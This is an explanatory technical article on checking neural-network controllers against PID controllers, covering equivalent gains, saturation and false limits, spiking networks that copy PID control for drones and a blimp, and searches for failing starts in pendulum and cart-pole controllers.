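The flights took place at a Norwegian airfield in September 2021, on one calm day and one with an average wind of 12.5 metres per second, 70 percent of the drone's cruising speed. The network followed a pilot's commands and flew a rectangular route. When the target angles jumped, it responded about as well as the PID controller of ArduPlane, a widely used open-source autopilot. Its elevon commands were 2 percent less smooth in the roll test and 44 percent less smooth in the pitch test, on a measure that combines the size and frequency of the movements. The comparison is rough because the aircraft was damaged between the two sets of runs, while not under the network's control, and flew the network's runs with a new wing and duct tape.

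The flights also exposed two defects from the list in the first section. The aircraft rolled more slowly to the left than to the right. Bøhn and colleagues traced this to the simulator, which made the propeller's twisting force much stronger than it is in reality, so the network had learned a bias to counteract it. They trained a new network without the simulated force, and it rolled more evenly in a brief flight test.

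The other defect was a standing error, which the PID controller did not have. The team tried a sum that didn't leak, a slower leak, a separate integrator outside the network, a different reward and training with disturbances. Some of these reduced the error but none removed it. The reward may be one cause, since it was the same for an error of 2.9 degrees as for none, but changing it did not remove the error. Bøhn and colleagues suggest that the larger errors in real flight pushed the network's tanh functions towards their flat ends, so that the running sum soon stopped affecting the command. If they are right, the network had a false limit on its integral action alone, because the elevons could move further but a growing sum could not make them do so. In another flight, the team estimated the standing error and shifted the target by that amount, which fully compensated for it.

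### From response curves to gains

To inspect the network, Bøhn and colleagues set its inputs to their values in steady level flight. The airspeed was 18 metres per second, the pitch angle and angle of attack had the values needed for lift, and all other inputs were zero. They varied one input at a time and recorded the two elevon commands. They kept the inputs constant over the ten time steps, so the curves show the response to a steady condition, not a sudden change.

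ArduPlane works with an elevator command for pitch and an aileron command for roll, so the team converted the network's outputs to the same form:

elevator = (left + right) / 2

aileron = (left − right) / 2

If the left elevon is at 10 degrees and the right at 4, the elevator command is 7 and the aileron command is 3. The slope of each converted curve at level flight is an equivalent gain, the gain a linear controller would need to respond the same way to a very small change.

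The autopilot's own gains needed some calculation too. ArduPlane first multiplies the roll error by a gain k to get a desired roll rate, and a second loop turns that rate into an aileron command. The overall gain on the roll error is therefore

k · (Kp · ν² + Kff · ν)

where Kp is the second loop's gain on the rate error, Kff is its gain on the desired rate itself, and ν is a reference airspeed divided by the actual airspeed.

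| Input varied | Command | Network | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll error | Aileron | 1.268 | 1.630 |
| Pitch error | Elevator | −3.320 | −1.081 |
| Running sum of roll error | Aileron | −0.005 | 0.052 |
| Running sum of pitch error | Elevator | 0.006 | −0.052 |
| Roll rate | Aileron | −0.008 | −0.024 |
| Pitch rate | Elevator | 0.223 | 0.031 |

The signs for pitch are reversed because a positive elevator command pushes the nose down. Bøhn and colleagues call the gains similar overall. That is fair for the roll error, where the network's gain is 22 percent lower than the autopilot's. In pitch, the network's gains have the same signs as the autopilot's, but its gain on the error is three times as large and its gain on the rate of rotation is seven times as large. The high rate gain damps the motion, and the network's pitch response did oscillate less in flight.

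These gains hold only for small errors. With a pitch error of 10 degrees, a gain of 3.32 would produce a command of 33 degrees of elevator, more than the elevons can deliver. The actual curves level off because of the tanh function. Bøhn and colleagues welcome this because it limits how far a faulty sensor can move the elevons, but they suspect that it also weakens the integral action.

The table also leaves out the network's own previous commands, which the curves showed had more effect on its command than any other input, probably because the training penalised abrupt changes. This makes the equivalent gains hard to compare with those of the PID controller. Suppose a network's command is 1.27 times the error plus half its previous command. A sweep with the previous command fixed at zero gives a slope of 1.27, but if the error persists, the command builds up to 1.27 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.54 times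 the error. The table may therefore understate how strongly the drone's network responds to a lasting error.

### Why one slope can mislead

In the table, the network's gains on the running sums have the opposite sign to the autopilot's, but Bøhn and colleagues warn against concluding that its integral action makes a standing error worse. The curves for these sums have a cubic shape. They slope the wrong way only in a small region around level flight, and beyond it they turn, so the integral action works in the right direction.

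To illustrate the problem with a made-up curve of this kind, suppose the running sum s contributes 0.1 · (s³ − s) to the command, and that a positive sum should make a positive contribution.

| Running sum s | Actual contribution | Prediction from the slope at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | −0.3 |

The slope at zero is −0.1, which is accurate for very small sums but has the wrong sign for sums above 1. Bøhn and colleagues say that a straight line fitted over a wider range would describe their curves better. For the made-up curve, the best-fitting line through the origin between −3 and 3 has a slope of 0.44, which has the right sign but doesn't show the region where the sum pushes the wrong way.

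Even a narrow wrong-sign region can matter when the sum leaks. A steady error of 0.01 builds up a sum of at most 1, so on the made-up curve any smaller steady error would keep the sum in that region permanently, and the integral term would slightly enlarge the error it should remove. Something similar may have contributed to the drone's standing error, though Bøhn and colleagues do not propose it.

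The sizes of these two gains are also doubtful. The network adds up the errors at each step, while the autopilot integrates them over time, so at 50 steps per second the network's total is about fifty times larger for the same errors. The article mentions no conversion.

Bøhn and colleagues conclude that the similarity of the gains "increases the trust" in the network, but add that the running sums and the memory of earlier steps complicate the analysis and limit what it can establish. Given the comparison, a gross defect near level flight, such as a reversed response to the roll error, is very unlikely. The comparison provides much less reassurance about how the network responds to large errors. The flights, not the comparison, revealed the slow left roll and the standing error.

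### Faults that need two inputs

Varying one input at a time takes only 500 evaluations for ten inputs with 50 values each. A full grid of the same values would take 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, evaluations, which would last about 3,000 years at a million per second. Varying one input at a time therefore leaves out nearly every combination, including all those in which two inputs are both far from their usual values.

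A false limit can hide there. Suppose a drone's roll command depends on its roll error r and its pitch error p, both between 0 and 30 degrees, as follows:

u = r − ReLU(r + p − 30)

When the pitch error is zero, the command equals the roll error over the whole range, and when the roll error is zero, the pitch error has no effect. Neither response curve shows a defect. But when the pitch error is 20 degrees, the command follows the roll error only up to 10 degrees and then stays there. The aircraft would roll sluggishly whenever it also had a large pitch error to correct.

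Plotting the command as a surface over two inputs would reveal this limit. Each surface takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 evaluations, and ten inputs form 45 pairs, for a total of 112,500. Even the 140 inputs of the drone's network would need only about 24 million evaluations, although a person would need a program to pick out the odd surfaces among the 9,730. The plots would still miss a fault that requires three unusual inputs at once.

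In *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, Li and van Kampen (2025) used such surfaces to compare ways of training controllers for a simulated air vehicle. One network turns the error in the angle of attack into a desired pitch rate, and another turns the pitch-rate error into a fin command. They plotted each network's output against the error and one other measurement, with a further input fixed at zero. With an existing training method, the surfaces were almost vertical near zero error and flat elsewhere. An error of about 0.1 degrees produced the largest possible command. This was the fins' physical limit rather than a false one, but the controller reached it far too early and switched back and forth between extremes.

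A slope at a single point would have described this controller badly, because the slope is enormous at zero error and practically zero at an error of 1 degree. Li and van Kampen also found that the final tanh function was so far into its flat region that further training could hardly change the weights. When they penalised abrupt changes in the command during training, the surfaces became less steep and the fin commands stayed within 6 degrees of zero, out of a possible 20.

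### Other operating points and the rest of the loop

A neural network's gains can change with operating conditions, so an engineer can repeat the sweeps at several speeds, loads or turning rates. Bøhn and colleagues did this for airspeed. Elevons have more effect at higher speed, so ArduPlane reduces its gains as airspeed rises. Its gain on the roll-rate error at 26 metres per second, the fastest starting speed in the network's training, is about half the gain at 18. The network had not learned to make this reduction. Its curves kept their shape and only shifted upwards with airspeed, which compensates for the different elevon setting that level flight then requires. At high speed it therefore corrects errors more forcefully than the autopilot's designers would advise, which the table of gains at 18 metres per second does not show.

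An analysis at a single operating point can even miss part of the network. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) studied small networks of 253 parameters that steer a tractor along a path, and calculated their equivalent gains for driving straight ahead. Four first-layer weights process the path's curvature. Because a straight path has zero curvature, these weights had no effect on the analysis, although the tractor needs them in every bend.

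Unlike the drone comparison, Oksanen's analysis combined the gains with a model of the tractor. A response curve describes only the controller, and a controller with sensible gains can still oscillate if the machine responds late. The drone had this problem with early versions of its network, and it oscillated so much that the team had to halve the commands to keep it in the air. The oscillations nearly disappeared after the team trained the network with a simulated delay of 100 milliseconds instead of 10.

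The tractor network had learned to steer a vehicle with a fast steering actuator. On a simulated tractor with a slower one, it failed on 352 of 512 test paths by straying more than 2 metres. The combined model gave a damping ratio of zero, so a small oscillation would never die away. Multiplying all the gains by the same factor raised the ratio to 0.32 at most, and the best version still failed on 170 paths, because the balance between the gains was wrong as well as their size.

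Oksanen also asked an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, to repair the network by rewriting its weights without running any simulation. Across ten attempts, networks with higher damping ratios almost always had fewer failures (rank correlation −0.98). This is good evidence that equivalent gains, combined with a model of the machine, can predict how it will behave, but it comes from ten variants of one network. The analysis also left out every saturation limit, so it could not have detected a false limit. One later repair had a stable loop according to the calculations but still failed on one of the 512 paths.

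The tractor network's output formula subtracts the response to a mirror image of the situation, so the network must steer equally hard to the left and to the right. The drone's network lacked this protection, which rules out a bias like the one in its roll response.

### Sampling along real trajectories

Engineers can record a flight or a drive and calculate the slopes at each moment, instead of choosing operating points by hand. The inputs then occur in realistic combinations. Li and van Kampen tracked the slopes of their two networks this way through a simulated flight. In later tests with altered aerodynamics, the two controllers with the steeper responses had average tracking errors about a sixth and a quarter as large as that of a more heavily smoothed controller.

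Other teams have summarised an input's influence over whole recordings. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020) used SHAP values to do this for a drone over 20 trajectories and 2,858 time steps. SHAP values estimate an input's contribution by trying it together with different sets of the other inputs. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) instead correlated the activity of individual neurons with the steering command during a drive on the training track. *Trajectory Planning and Control near the Limits* (2026) examined a network that steers a small race car and found that the point 0.2 seconds ahead on the planned path had the most influence on the current command, evidently because the network had learned to allow for a delay in the steering.

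A recording contains only the situations that arose, so large errors are again scarce, and averaging further obscures their effect. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which concerns industrial air compressors, gives a common formula that averages the absolute value of the slope over all recorded states. On the normally distributed errors of the previous section, the two-neuron controller would average 0.997, almost the same as a perfect controller's 1. With errors spread evenly from −10 to 10, it would average 0.3. Taking the absolute value also means that a region where the controller pushes the wrong way is counted as if it responded correctly.

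Plotting the individual slopes against the size of the error avoids both problems, as long as the recordings include start-ups, gusts and sudden changes of target. Covering input combinations that no recording contains requires a proof over a whole input region, which *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) attempts for a small drone.

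## Drone and blimp networks trained to copy a PID controller

The fixed-wing drone's network learned by trial and error, and Bøhn and colleagues compared it with a PID autopilot only afterwards. When a network learns by imitating a PID controller, engineers can calculate the correct command at every moment of a recording and compare the network's output with it. Researchers at Delft University of Technology trained such networks for an indoor blimp in 2023 and for a palm-sized drone in 2024. Some of them responded late, damped the motion too weakly or failed to integrate, but these faults barely showed in their average errors.

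Both copies were spiking neural networks, whose neurons send each other brief pulses, called spikes, instead of continuous numbers. In the drone's network, each neuron stores two values, a current i and a potential v, and updates them at every time step:

i(new) = a · i + weighted sum of incoming spikes

v(new) = b · v + i

The leak factors a and b lie between 0 and 1, so old inputs fade. When v passes a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and v returns to zero. The network's command is a weighted sum of the last layer's spikes, each 0 or 1. Specialised chips can save energy by skipping neurons that are not spiking, so the approach appeals to builders of small aircraft. Both Delft networks, however, ran on ordinary processors.

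The leak can cause a dead zone. With b = 0.8 and a constant current i, the potential settles at i / (1 − 0.8) = 5i. If the threshold is 1, the neuron never fires for a current below 0.2, so a small enough error produces no response.

### Training data for the Crazyflie

The drone was a Crazyflie, a quadrotor that weighed 35 grams with its extra processor. Stroobants, De Wagter and de Croon (2024), in *Neuromorphic Attitude Estimation and Control*, replaced two parts of its software with one network. The first part estimates the drone's tilt from its motion sensors, and the second is a PID controller that turns the tilt error into commands for the motors. The team flew the drone by hand for 20 minutes with the original software and recorded at 500 Hz, which gives 600,000 time steps. They cut the recordings into sequences of 2,000 steps, or 4 seconds, and trained the network to minimise

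loss = MSE + ½ · (1 − ρ)

where MSE is the mean square difference between the two outputs and ρ is their correlation. The correlation is 1 when the outputs rise and fall in exact proportion, even if one is always larger or differs by a constant.

Adding the correlation to the loss does little to expose a false limit. The two-neuron controller reproduced 99.96 percent of the reference's variation on ordinary errors, so its correlation with the reference was at least 0.9998, and the extra term would have added at most 0.0001 to its loss.

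Stroobants and colleagues trained the estimating and controlling parts separately, partly to keep the estimator from learning to repeat the target angle and ignore the sensors. In the recordings, the PID controller kept the drone close to its target angle, so a network that received the target could estimate the tilt well this way. In flight, its estimate would stay close to the target even when the drone was far off, and the controller would correct very little. The team removed every connection from the target to the estimating part. An engineer could also test for this shortcut with a sweep, changing the target while holding the sensor readings fixed and checking that the estimated tilt stays the same.

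### Finding a lag by shifting the recordings

Early versions of the network made the real drone oscillate. To find the cause, Stroobants and colleagues correlated the PID controller's output with the network's output d steps later, for a range of values of d. If the network copied the controller without delay, the correlation would peak at d = 0. For the Crazyflie network, it peaked at 5 to 6 steps, so the network's commands came 10 to 12 milliseconds late. The researchers attribute the delay to the network's leaking currents and potentials, which need several steps to respond to a new input.

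Whether an ordinary score reveals such a lag depends on how fast the commands change. Suppose the PID command is a sine wave and the network copies it perfectly but 12 milliseconds late.

| Frequency of the command | Correlation without a time shift | Root mean square error, as a share of the command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 0.997 | 8% |
| 5 Hz | 0.93 | 37% |
| 10 Hz | 0.73 | 74% |

If a recording consists mostly of slow commands, the overall correlation stays high. The fast changes come largely from the derivative term, which damps the motion. Late damping no longer opposes the motion at the right moment, so the drone starts to oscillate.

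The team roughly cancelled the network's own delay by training its controlling part to output the command that the PID controller would give about 6 steps later.

### Disturbed flights and flights with the network in control

A good PID controller seldom makes large errors, so the team collected two more kinds of recording. In the first, they added random disturbances to the controller's commands. Each time step had a 1 percent chance of a disturbance, which lasted 0.2 seconds and was up to half the maximum command. The drone was disturbed for at least half the time.

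For the second kind of recording, the first version of the network flew the drone while the software logged what the PID controller would have commanded in the same situation. These recordings include the PID controller's corrections for states that the network's mistakes lead to, which the PID controller might never have reached when flying the drone itself.

Neither method guarantees coverage of the largest errors, because the disturbances stop at half the maximum command and a network that already flies tolerably well keeps its errors fairly small. To save computing time, the team later removed 100 of the 430 neurons, choosing those with the smallest total contribution to the output on a set of test sequences. This could have made the network worse at large errors, because a neuron that fires only during rare large errors contributes little to that total. Removing it would hardly change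 the mean square error but could create a false limit. Response curves plotted before and after the removal, up to the largest error expected in flight, would show whether this happened.

### Tracking error and spread between runs

The team flew four versions of the network and the original PID controller ten times each. In every run, the target roll angle jumped from 0 to 10 degrees, then to −10, then back to 0, over 7.5 seconds in all.

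| Controller | Tracking error (root mean square) | Average spread between runs | Rise time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 2.67° | 0.23 | 125 ms |
| Network, time shift and extra recordings | 3.03° | 0.77 | 145 ms |
| Network, extra recordings only | 3.10° | 0.95 | 130 ms |
| Network, time shift only | 3.24° | 0.92 | 145 ms |
| Network, neither | 3.14° | 1.16 | 135 ms |

The best network's tracking error was only 13 percent larger than the PID controller's, even though its task was harder because it also had to estimate the tilt. But the network's runs varied more than three times as much as the PID controller's.

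The time shift alone increased the tracking error from 3.14 to 3.24 degrees but reduced the spread from 1.16 to 0.92. An engineer who looked only at the tracking error would have rejected this change, even though it made the drone oscillate less. Stroobants and colleagues say their training changes reduced the error from 3.24 to 3.03 degrees, but 3.24 is the error with the time shift alone. The network with neither change had an error of 3.14 degrees, so the full improvement is 0.11 degrees.

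The tracking error depends heavily on how fast the drone responds, since no drone can jump to a new angle. Suppose a drone did nothing for 0.089 seconds after each of the three jumps and then took up the new angle exactly. Its score would be

√((10² + 20² + 10²) · 0.089 / 7.5) = 2.67°

which equals the PID controller's. The networks with the time shift had the slowest rise times, and this may be why the shift alone made the score worse. With ten runs each and differences of about 0.1 degrees, chance may also have affected the order of the four networks.

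### Two networks for the blimp

The blimp had to hold a set height, using a distance sensor and two rotors that could push it up or down. Burgers, Stroobants and de Croon split the PID controller into two parts and trained a separate network of 80 neurons to copy each (*Evolving Spiking Neural Networks to Mimic PID Control for Autonomous Blimps*, 2023). One network copied the proportional and derivative terms, which change quickly, and the other copied the slow integral term. The sum of their outputs drove the rotors.

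The team trained the networks with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many slightly different networks and concentrates on the better ones, rather than with gradients. The loss was the mean absolute error plus 1 − ρ. The team had found that squared error put too much weight on the brief misses after a change of target and led to more oscillation once the blimp had settled. Absolute error avoids this, but it also penalises rare large misses less, so there is less pressure during training to correct a false limit.

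Burgers and colleagues also guarded against two of the defects described earlier. To prevent the dead zone, they added a constant to each input neuron's current so that errors near zero would still produce spikes. They arranged the input neurons in pairs with opposite signs so that positive and negative errors would produce similar spike patterns.

The team compared four designs for the proportional-derivative network. One used plain leaky neurons, and the others added connections within the hidden layer, thresholds that adapt to incoming spikes, or both. Their losses on a 500-second test set were similar, at 0.68 for the plain design and 0.73 or 0.74 for the others, but a plot of their responses to a single change of target showed a clear difference. About four seconds after the change, as the blimp neared its new height, the derivative term should have counteracted the proportional term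 to prevent overshoot. Only the plain design did this sufficiently.

In flight, the plain design held the blimp to within about 6 cm of its target, with small oscillations. A conventional proportional-derivative controller oscillated by the same amount, so the network was probably not the cause. The team traced the oscillations to a real dead zone in the motors, which did not respond to commands between −0.1 and 0.1. Without the conventional controller for comparison, an engineer might have looked for the dead zone in the network.

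### A constant bias in place of integration

The integral network could fail in a different way, by learning a constant. Suppose the blimp is always slightly too heavy and needs a motor command of 0.8 to hold its height. In every recording, the PID controller's integral term settles at 0.8, so a network can match it by always adding 0.8, with no memory of past errors. It would do well on any test with the same blimp, but if some helium leaked out and holding height took a command of 1.2, the network would still add 0.8 and the blimp would settle below its target. The steady-error test from the first section would expose this, because the added command would stay level instead of climbing.

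Burgers and colleagues therefore trained the integral network on a simulated blimp whose buoyancy changed at random with every new target, so no single constant could fit the data. They also mention an earlier blimp network, trained only at neutral buoyancy, that could not remove the standing error after a slight change in weight.

Learning integration required variation in the data, but even with it, the plain leaky neurons, which had made the best proportional-derivative network, failed to learn integration. The other three designs learned it, and none clearly outperformed the others on the test data. In flight with added weight, the design with adaptive thresholds settled within about 2 cm of the target height and the other two within about 5 cm.

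The Crazyflie team also had difficulty tuning a network's memory for integration, because the stored value fades if the feedback within the network is slightly too weak and grows without limit if it is slightly too strong. The team solved this by setting both leak factors of ten neurons to exactly 1, so that nothing faded, and training only the connections into and out of them. The current of such a neuron is a running sum, and the neuron fires more often as the sum grows, up to once per time step. Once the current exceeds the threshold, the neuron fires at every step, and further growth in the sum no longer changes its output.

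### The ceiling on a bounded network

The limit of one spike per step is an instance of a more general result, which Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, state for networks with memory. Consider a network whose command is a weighted sum of n hidden values plus a constant:

u = W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + … + Wₙhₙ + b

If no hidden value can exceed 1 in size, then

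|u| ≤ |W₁| + |W₂| + … + |Wₙ| + |b|

for any input, however long it lasts. A PID controller with integral action has no such ceiling, because a constant error adds the same amount to its running sum at every step. Its command must eventually exceed whatever ceiling the network has. The result covers a standard LSTM, a widely used network with internal memory, whatever its size. It also covers a spiking network with a weighted sum as its output, because a spike is never larger than 1.

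For example, a controller with Ki = 1, no proportional or derivative term and a time step of 0.1 seconds raises its command by 0.1 per step when the error is constant at 1. If the network has 50 hidden values, each with an output weight of 0.1, and no constant term, its output cannot exceed 5.

| Time with an error of 1 | PID command | Best possible copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 | 1 |
| 4 s | 4 | 4 |
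| 5 s | 5 | 5 |
| 10 s | 10 | 5 |
| 20 s | 20 | 5 |

The copy can match the PID controller perfectly for 5 seconds and then fall steadily further behind. A 4-second test, the length of the Crazyflie's training sequences, would end before this happened. With an error of 0.1, the ceiling would take 50 seconds to appear.

Félix-Arredondo and colleagues checked the bound on 40 LSTMs with random weights, and it held for all of them. Under a constant error, a PID controller with Ki = 1 exceeded the networks' ceilings after 56 to 897 steps. The team also trained LSTMs to output a running sum, using sequences of 32 to 256 steps. The normalised error was 0.02 to 0.07 on sequences of up to 128 steps, but about 0.9 at 2,048 steps. The ceiling may not be the only cause, since some of these networks took their output directly from the LSTM's internal memory, which the bound doesn't cover. Tests on sequences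 no longer than those used in training would have missed the failure.

Real actuators saturate too, as Félix-Arredondo and colleagues point out. Once software clips every command to the actuator's range, no controller can apply more than the limit, so the result no longer distinguishes the PID controller from the network. The important question is then whether the network has learned to integrate within that range, which only experiments can establish.

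The reply holds only if the network's ceiling is at least as high as the actuator's limit. The blimp's motors accepted commands up to 3.3, so a ceiling of 5 would do no harm there, but it would be a false limit for an actuator that accepts commands up to 10. An engineer can check for this in a few seconds by adding up the output weights. If the sum is below the actuator's limit, the network can't use the actuator's whole range. A higher sum doesn't prove that it can, because the hidden values may never all reach their extremes together.

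### An explicit memory for the running sum

To avoid the ceiling, designers can store the running sum outside the bounded part of the network. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues write the PID controller as a small recurrent network that remembers two numbers, the running sum I and the previous error. Its command is

u = c₁ · I(previous) + c₂ · e(previous) + c₀ · e(now)

with c₁ = Ki, c₂ = −Kd / Δt and c₀ = Kp + Ki · Δt + Kd / Δt. This is the PID law rearranged, and the team claims no novelty for it. For the cruise control of the first section, with gains of 5, 0.5 and 2 and a time step of one second, the three weights are 0.5, −2 and 7.5. If the previous sum was 26 and the error has shrunk from 5 to 4 km/h, the command is 13 − 10 + 30 = 33 percent, as before. In 10,000 test sequences, the network and the ordinary formula agreed to within rounding error.

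An inspector can also read the gains from this network, since Ki = c₁, Kd = −c₂ · Δt and Kp = c₀ − c₁ · Δt + c₂. The gains are less informative when designers add a second, bounded network to improve on the PID law. In simulations of three kinds of machine, adding such a network to a carefully tuned PID controller lowered the cost function by 1.9 to 3.5 percent. But for two of the three, the added network's output was on average at least as large as the command that reached the actuator, so an inspector could learn little about how those controllers behave from the PID gains alone.

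Designers can also construct a spiking controller directly from a known control law. *Emulation-based Neuromorphic Control for the Stabilization of LTI Systems* (2025) uses two neurons, each imitating a ReLU neuron, to reproduce a law that multiplies the measurement by a fixed gain. It proves that the accumulated difference between the intended command and the spikes never exceeds a fixed constant, a guarantee that imitation learning does not offer. However, the law has no integral term, so the result does not solve the problem of the running sum.

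### Saturation cases for a flapping-wing robot

*Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (El Filali, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-gram mechanical butterfly whose spiking networks copy a filter that estimates its orientation and a PID controller for pitch and heading. Recordings of normal flight rarely show what a controller should do at its limits. To address this, the team added about 150 minutes of synthetic flight data to about 10 minutes of real flight, recorded in segments of 2 to 14 seconds.

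The team first replayed real sensor recordings through an offline copy of the flight software and confirmed that it gave the same outputs as in the air. They then invented trajectories with slow sweeps, random offsets, delayed tracking, recovery from upsets and saturation, calculated what the sensors would have measured, and used the offline software to compute the correct output for each moment. This gave the network examples of saturation that would have been hard to collect in flight. Feofilov and colleagues recommend deliberately including such cases. The team did not measure the benefit, because their tests outside the training conditions varied only the flapping frequency.

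Those tests did expose another fault in one version of the controller, which produced the complete wing commands, including the regular beat. It reproduced the teacher's commands well on held-out recordings near the usual 3.25 beats per second, but its commands became irregular at 2, 3 and 4 beats per second. The team switched to a version in which a fixed sine formula generates the beat and the network only shifts the wings' average position.

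This version flew stably, and El Filali and colleagues report that its heading command differed from the PID controller's by 0.86 degrees on average. The PID controller multiplied the heading error by 0.15, so for the typical heading error of 8.88 degrees it would have commanded a correction of only about 1.3 degrees, and the copy was off by roughly two thirds of that. The difference may come from the network that estimates the heading rather than the controlling network. The heading estimates were off by 6.43 degrees, and multiplying that by 0.15 gives 0.96 degrees, enough to account for the whole difference. Feeding the controlling network the original filter's estimates would show which of the two networks needs repair.

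## Pendulum and cart-pole controllers with high scores and persistent failures

The networks in the previous section were trained to copy a PID controller, so engineers could score them by their average error. A network trained by reinforcement learning usually has no controller to copy, and researchers score it by its mean return over a set of trials. This average can hide failures too. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) searched for starting states from which high-scoring controllers fail, and proved that some of the failures never end.

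### Two balancing tasks

In the first task, a motor at the pivot must swing a pendulum up and hold it upright. If θ is the angle from upright in radians and a is the motor's torque, the simulated pendulum's acceleration is

θ″ = 15 · sin θ + 3a

The simulator limits the torque to between −2 and 2, so the motor contributes at most 6 to the angular acceleration, while gravity contributes up to 15. The motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 24 degrees of upright or of hanging straight down, where |sin θ| is at most 0.4. To raise the pendulum from the bottom to the top, the motor has to swing it back and forth to build up speed.

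The reward at each step is −θ² − 0.1ω² − 0.001a², where ω is the turning speed. The best possible reward is zero, and a pendulum hanging motionless gets −π², or −9.87. A trial lasts 200 steps of 0.05 seconds.

In the second task, cart-pole swing-up, a motor pushes a cart along a track to swing up and balance a pole hinged to the cart. The reward at each step is cos θ, which is 1 when the pole is upright and −1 when it hangs down. A trial lasts 500 steps of 0.01 seconds but ends early if the cart leaves the track, so the return cannot exceed 500.

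### Equal scores in one simulator

For the pendulum, Cyranka and colleagues compared a deep network with a formula that Landajuela and colleagues published in 2021:

a = −7.08 · sin θ − (13.39 · sin θ + 3.12 · ω) / cos θ + 0.27

Near upright, cos θ is about 1 and sin θ is about θ, so the formula is roughly −20.5θ − 3.1ω + 0.27, which is a proportional-derivative controller with a small constant added. Below the horizontal, cos θ is negative, so the speed term changes sign. The torque then pushes in the direction of motion, which makes the pendulum swing higher.

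The formula's mean return over 100 trials was −150 and the network's was −149. The returns' standard deviation of about 87 makes each mean uncertain by about 9 points, so the two controllers were equally good by this measure.

The team then changed how the simulator calculates each step. The training simulator used semi-implicit Euler, which updates the turning speed first and uses the new speed to update the angle. Explicit Euler updates the angle with the old speed. Suppose the pendulum is at 10 degrees, turning at −20 degrees per second, with an acceleration of 100 degrees per second squared. After 0.05 seconds, the semi-implicit method puts it at 9.25 degrees and the explicit method at 9 degrees. With explicit Euler, each command affects the angle one step later, and a freely swinging pendulum gains a little energy at every step.

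| Controller | Mean return, semi-implicit (as in training) | Mean return, explicit | Average difference from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | 18 |
| Landajuela's formula | −150 | −703 | 577 |
| 10-neuron copy of the deep network | −157 | −304 | 188 |
| Copied formula, re-tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 | 538 |
| Copied formula, re-tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | 479 |

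The last three controllers began as simplified copies of the deep network. The team re-tuned the two copied formulas to maximise return.

Cyranka and colleagues also report that Landajuela's formula does worse when the step size is halved. With semi-implicit Euler, its mean return fell from −150 to −318, but the deep network's also fell, from −149 to −298, apparently because the same trial then contains twice as many steps. After adjusting for this, the formula's return fell by only about 6 percent. The explicit method caused nearly all of the formula's decline.

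### Searching for the worst start

A mean return can miss rare failures, just as the average error missed the two-neuron network's false limit. If one starting state in a thousand led to failure, about 90 percent of 100-trial tests would include no failures.

The team searched for bad starting states with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. It proposes starting states, simulates each one for a fixed number of steps, adds up the penalty and makes its next proposals near the worst ones. For the pendulum, the penalty is the reward with its sign reversed. Falsification tools search in a similar way, but they look for violations of a written requirement instead of maximising a penalty.

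The search looks for persistent solutions, which are trajectories that never come within a chosen distance of the target state during the trial. A persistent solution may still reach the target after the trial ends, but a periodic orbit never does, because it returns exactly to an earlier state and repeats forever.

| Controller | Worst return found, semi-implicit | Worst return found, explicit |
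|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −426 | −401 |
| 10-neuron copy | −927 | −747 |
| Landajuela's formula | −874 | −5,391 |
| Copied and re-tuned formula | −9,870 | Not listed |

These trials lasted 1,000 steps, but a controller loses almost nothing once it has balanced the pendulum, so the extra length matters mainly when the controller fails. The deep network's worst loss was nearly three times its average. Some of this loss is unavoidable from a difficult start, since a controller loses about 400 points if the pendulum hangs for two seconds. The search found no periodic orbit for this network.

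The worst figure in the table is fairly harmless. It equals 1,000 × π², the loss of a pendulum that hangs motionless throughout. Every term in the re-tuned formulas contains sin θ or ω, so they command no torque when the pendulum is at rest at the bottom. Landajuela's formula avoids this because its constant of 0.27 gives the pendulum a push. A real pendulum would never be perfectly still. From starts within a thousandth of a radian of the bottom, one re-tuned formula got the pendulum upright after 9 to 11 seconds, though that is about as long as a whole scored trial.

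A shorter formula from the same workflow has a more serious defect. When started at 2.73 radians, it lost 7,483 points in 50 seconds and never reached the top. At that angle, about 24 degrees from hanging straight down, sin θ is 0.4 and the motor's full torque balances gravity. The loss is consistent with the pendulum staying there, since holding still at that angle would lose about 7,460 points. The formula applies full torque towards upright when it should let the pendulum swing back first. The torque limit is real in this case, but together with the formula it creates a second resting point.

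When Landajuela's formula fails, the pendulum keeps spinning. Under explicit Euler integration with the original step size, it makes a full turn every 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds, and passes the top too fast to stop. The formula takes energy out while the pendulum is above the horizontal and puts it back while the pendulum is below.

A failure that appears when the simulator changes might be an artefact of the new simulator. Cyranka and colleagues proved that the spinning orbit also exists at several smaller step sizes. The time per turn is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

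| Step size | Time per turn, explicit | Time per turn, semi-implicit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1.66 s | 2.02 s |
| 0.005 s | 1.79 s | 1.99 s |
| 0.0025 s | 1.80 s | 1.90 s |
| 0.001 s | 1.84 s | 1.87 s |

Both methods approach the true motion as the steps get smaller, and here their results converge on about 1.85 seconds. This is good evidence that an accurately simulated pendulum would also spin if the formula updated its command almost continuously, a fault that the coarse simulator used in training had hidden.

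### A cart that runs away

On cart-pole swing-up, the mean return was more informative. In the training simulator, which used explicit Euler, the deep network scored 383, a 25-neuron copy 333 and a copied formula 334. But the reward depends only on the pole's angle, so a controller can score well while the cart gathers speed. For their search, the team therefore used the penalty

−cos θ + ½ · (pole's turning speed)² + ½ · (cart's speed)²

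and let the trial continue after the cart left the track. With this penalty, the average gap between the formula and the deep network was much larger, 2,257 against 426 in the training simulator.

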